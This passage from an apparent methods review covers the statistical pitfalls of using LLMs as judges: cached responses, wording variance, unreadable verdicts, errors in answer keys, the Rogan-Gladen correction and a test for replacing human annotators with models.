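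A judge can also look consistent because the software reuses saved responses. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated calls at first returned a saved copy of the earlier response, which made random variation appear to be zero.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) demonstrates a related weakness in classical reliability statistics. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against lists of ten points. A standard reliability coefficient was almost the same for its verdicts (0.5223) as for the error-free answer key (0.5231). The coefficient mainly described the set of answers. Comparing the verdicts with the key showed that the judge accepted 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected 0.1% of those that were present.

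Many different judges can agree and still be wrong. On a set of news summaries, going from ten items and one judge to 50 items and nine judges raised Anand's measure of reliability from 0.71 to 0.96. The rank correlation with human experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and had stopped improving before the largest design.

Rewording the judge's instructions can reveal variation that reruns miss. Suppose a judge always accepts a certain false answer under one wording and always rejects it under another. Rerunning the judge with either wording gives the same verdict every time, but the soundness error depends on which wording is used.

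Zhu repeatedly simulated a study of AI judges with 210 answers and three wordings. The estimates of the variance due to wording averaged about 0.18, which was correct, but their standard deviation across simulated studies was also 0.18. Three wordings can show that wording affects the results, but estimating the variance precisely takes many more.

The experimenter also needs to repeat each wording, because random variation between calls looks like an effect of wording. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving a judge identical instructions under different labels, so the true wording effect was zero. With two calls for each combination of label and presentation order, the ordinary estimate of the effect was 0.041 and their corrected estimate was −0.005. The correction subtracts the variation between calls, as the earlier pilot calculation does for tasks.

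The correction reduced Qwen3.6-27B's apparent sensitivity to wording on LLMBar by about 90% in a test with two calls each for 24 real wordings in both orders. In another comparison, it reversed which of two judges seemed more sensitive.

### When the software cannot read the verdict

The software that extracts a verdict from a judge's text sometimes fails. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, describes how such failures undermined its own debate experiment. Pairs of AI judges spent up to three rounds discussing which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. If it couldn't read a later one, it kept the previous verdict.

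The largest gain in accuracy, 31.7 points between the first round and the final decision, came when Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger model, GLM-5.1. The debate may have given the weaker model good reasons to change its answers, the weaker model may have copied the stronger one, or many first verdicts may have been unreadable.

Suppose 40% of first verdicts are unreadable and counted as A, the rest are right 80% of the time, and A is the right answer half the time. First-round accuracy is then 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50%, or 68%. If every final verdict is readable and 80% are right, accuracy appears to rise by 12 points even though the judges' judgement has not improved. The researchers saved neither the raw responses nor a record of which ones the software could read, so nobody can check whether this happened. They rightly don't credit the gain to debate.

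A default verdict can distort measured soundness just as easily. If the judge accepts 20% of false answers when its verdict is readable, and 10% of verdicts are unreadable, the measured soundness error is 28% if unreadable verdicts count as acceptances and 18% if they count as rejections. Excluding them gives 20%, which is misleading if verdicts tend to be unreadable on hard tasks. Reporting all three figures shows how much the result depends on the way unreadable verdicts are counted.

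Other studies show that the effect can be large:

- The software could not read 30 of the 210 outputs in Zhu's study, including every output for two of the 15 questions. For pass-or-fail decisions requiring five of the ten points, accuracy was 92.8% without the unreadable outputs, 85.2% if they counted as fails and 79.5% if they counted as errors.
- Messing excluded an MMLU wording that did not tell the model to answer with a letter, which left many responses cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.
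- In one of Feng and colleagues' tests, 81.74% of Claude Haiku's outputs were invalid, so they analysed it separately.

To expose these failures, a log needs to record the raw text of every response, the verdict from every round, whether the software could read that verdict and, if not, which rule applied. It also needs the exact instructions, the model version and the provider's identifier for each response. Anand discovered the saved copies through those identifiers. The experimenter can then compare the share of unreadable verdicts under each protocol before comparing the protocols' soundness.

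### Errors in the answer key

As with the faulty programming tests in BigCodeBench, a judge who accepts a true answer that the key marks false appears to make a soundness error. Medical researchers face the same problem when they test a new diagnostic method against an imperfect one, and Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derives the formulas. For a verification protocol, they reduce to

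measured soundness error = (1 − *w*)*s* + *w*(1 − *c*),

where *s* and *c* are the true soundness and completeness errors and *w* is the share of answers marked false that are really true.

Suppose the key mislabels 5% of true answers and 5% of false ones, and the completeness error is 5%. If half the answers are false, *w* is 5%. If only one in ten is false, *w* rises to 32%, because there are many more true answers to mislabel.

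| True soundness error | Measured, if half the answers are false | Measured, if one in ten is false |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.8% | 44.1% |
| 15% | 19.0% | 40.7% |
| 1% | 5.7% | 31.2% |

So errors in the answer key hide the difference between a good protocol and an excellent one, especially when the AI system is usually right. They can also create a difference that doesn't exist. If two protocols both have a soundness error of 20%, but one accepts 95% of true answers and the other 80%, their measured soundness errors in the last column's setting are 44.1% and 39.3%, so the protocol that accepts more true answers looks less sound.

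An analyst who knows the key's error rates can reverse the calculation. Let *s*′ and *p*′ be the judge's measured acceptance rates for answers marked false and answers marked true, and let *v* be the share of answers marked true that are really false. Then

*s* = [(1 − *v*)*s*′ − *wp*′] / (1 − *v* − *w*).

The correction adds uncertainty. Consider an example in which the key marks 500 answers as false, 10% of all answers are actually false, and the true soundness error is 20%. The corrected estimate then has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, even if the key's error rates are known exactly. With a perfect key for the same answers, the standard error would be 2.2 points.

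In practice, someone has to estimate those rates. If the 5% error rate for true answers comes from checking 200 of them, its standard error is 1.5 points. Moving the error rate up or down by that amount changes the corrected soundness error from 20% to about 7% or 30%. It would be far more useful to have experts recheck the 500 answers marked false, about 160 of which would turn out to be true.

Sherwin's formulas also assume that the judge and the answer key make mistakes independently. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* states the same assumption for one of the three correction methods it compares. If related AI models wrote the key and judged the answers, they may share mistakes, which would make the judge look more accurate than it is.

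### Correcting an AI judge's scores

A similar correction applies when researchers use an AI judge to estimate how many of a system's answers are right. Lee and colleagues use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

share of right answers = (acceptance rate − *s*) / (1 − *s* − *c*).

Protocol A from the first section accepted 62.5% of answers, with a soundness error of 30% and a completeness error of 5%. The formula gives (62.5 − 30)/65, or 50%, which is correct.

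The two error rates come from a calibration set of answers that people have also labelled. With 100 true and 100 false answers in that set, the 95% interval around that 50% is ±7.7 points, no matter how many more answers the judge evaluates. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling more answers of whichever kind, true or false, contributes more to the uncertainty. With the same 200 labels, that means about 136 false answers and 64 true ones, which narrows the interval only to ±7.2 points.

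They also give an example in which about 200 calibration answers bring the interval's total width below 10 points. In that example the estimated share of right answers is zero, so half the interval lies below zero and is cut off. Most real cases would need more calibration answers to reach that width.

Small calibration sets can make the result useless. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), with 48 calibration examples per condition, a corrected difference could lie anywhere between −14.6 and +19.7 points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one error rate for a film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected percentages were below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when 1 − *s* − *c* is small, that is, when the judge barely distinguishes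 true answers from false ones.

The calibration answers must also resemble the ones being scored. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the mix of right and wrong answers changes, but fails if the judge's error rates change. Claude Haiku 4.5's soundness error on Humanity's Last Exam was about twice that on GPQA Diamond, so error rates measured on one set would give the wrong correction on the other.

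### Replacing human annotators

If experts are too expensive, researchers may want an AI model to label answers in their place. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, propose a test of whether that is justified, which works as follows:

1. At least three people label each item, though not necessarily the same three.
2. The software draws a random sample of items with replacement and three human labels for each, then replaces one of the three with the model's label.
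3. It measures agreement among the labels before and after the replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.
4. It repeats this hundreds of times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the samples, the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10%.

If human agreement is 0.6, disagreement is 0.4, so agreement may fall by at most 0.04. This is a non-inferiority test whose margin grows as human agreement falls. A model that labels at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

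In the main simulations, models that made fewer errors than the human annotators passed 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. Models that made more errors passed less than 5% of the time. These simulations used four possible labels. Binary labels, such as "true" and "false", require more items, so checking an answer key takes at least 100 items with three annotations each.

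On 20 real datasets, AI models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations with one standard prompt, and in 95 when each model used its best prompt. The models that passed with 300 items needed a median of 111 items to pass. This median somewhat understates the number of items needed, because it excludes models that failed with 300 items and uses the smallest sample at which each of the others passed.

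A model passes if it agrees closely enough with the human annotators, who may themselves be wrong. On CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known labels, people were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. The test worked well there, but a model with the same accuracy as the people would still mislabel about 6% of the photographs. An answer key with that many errors could not show whether a protocol's soundness error was 1% or 2%.
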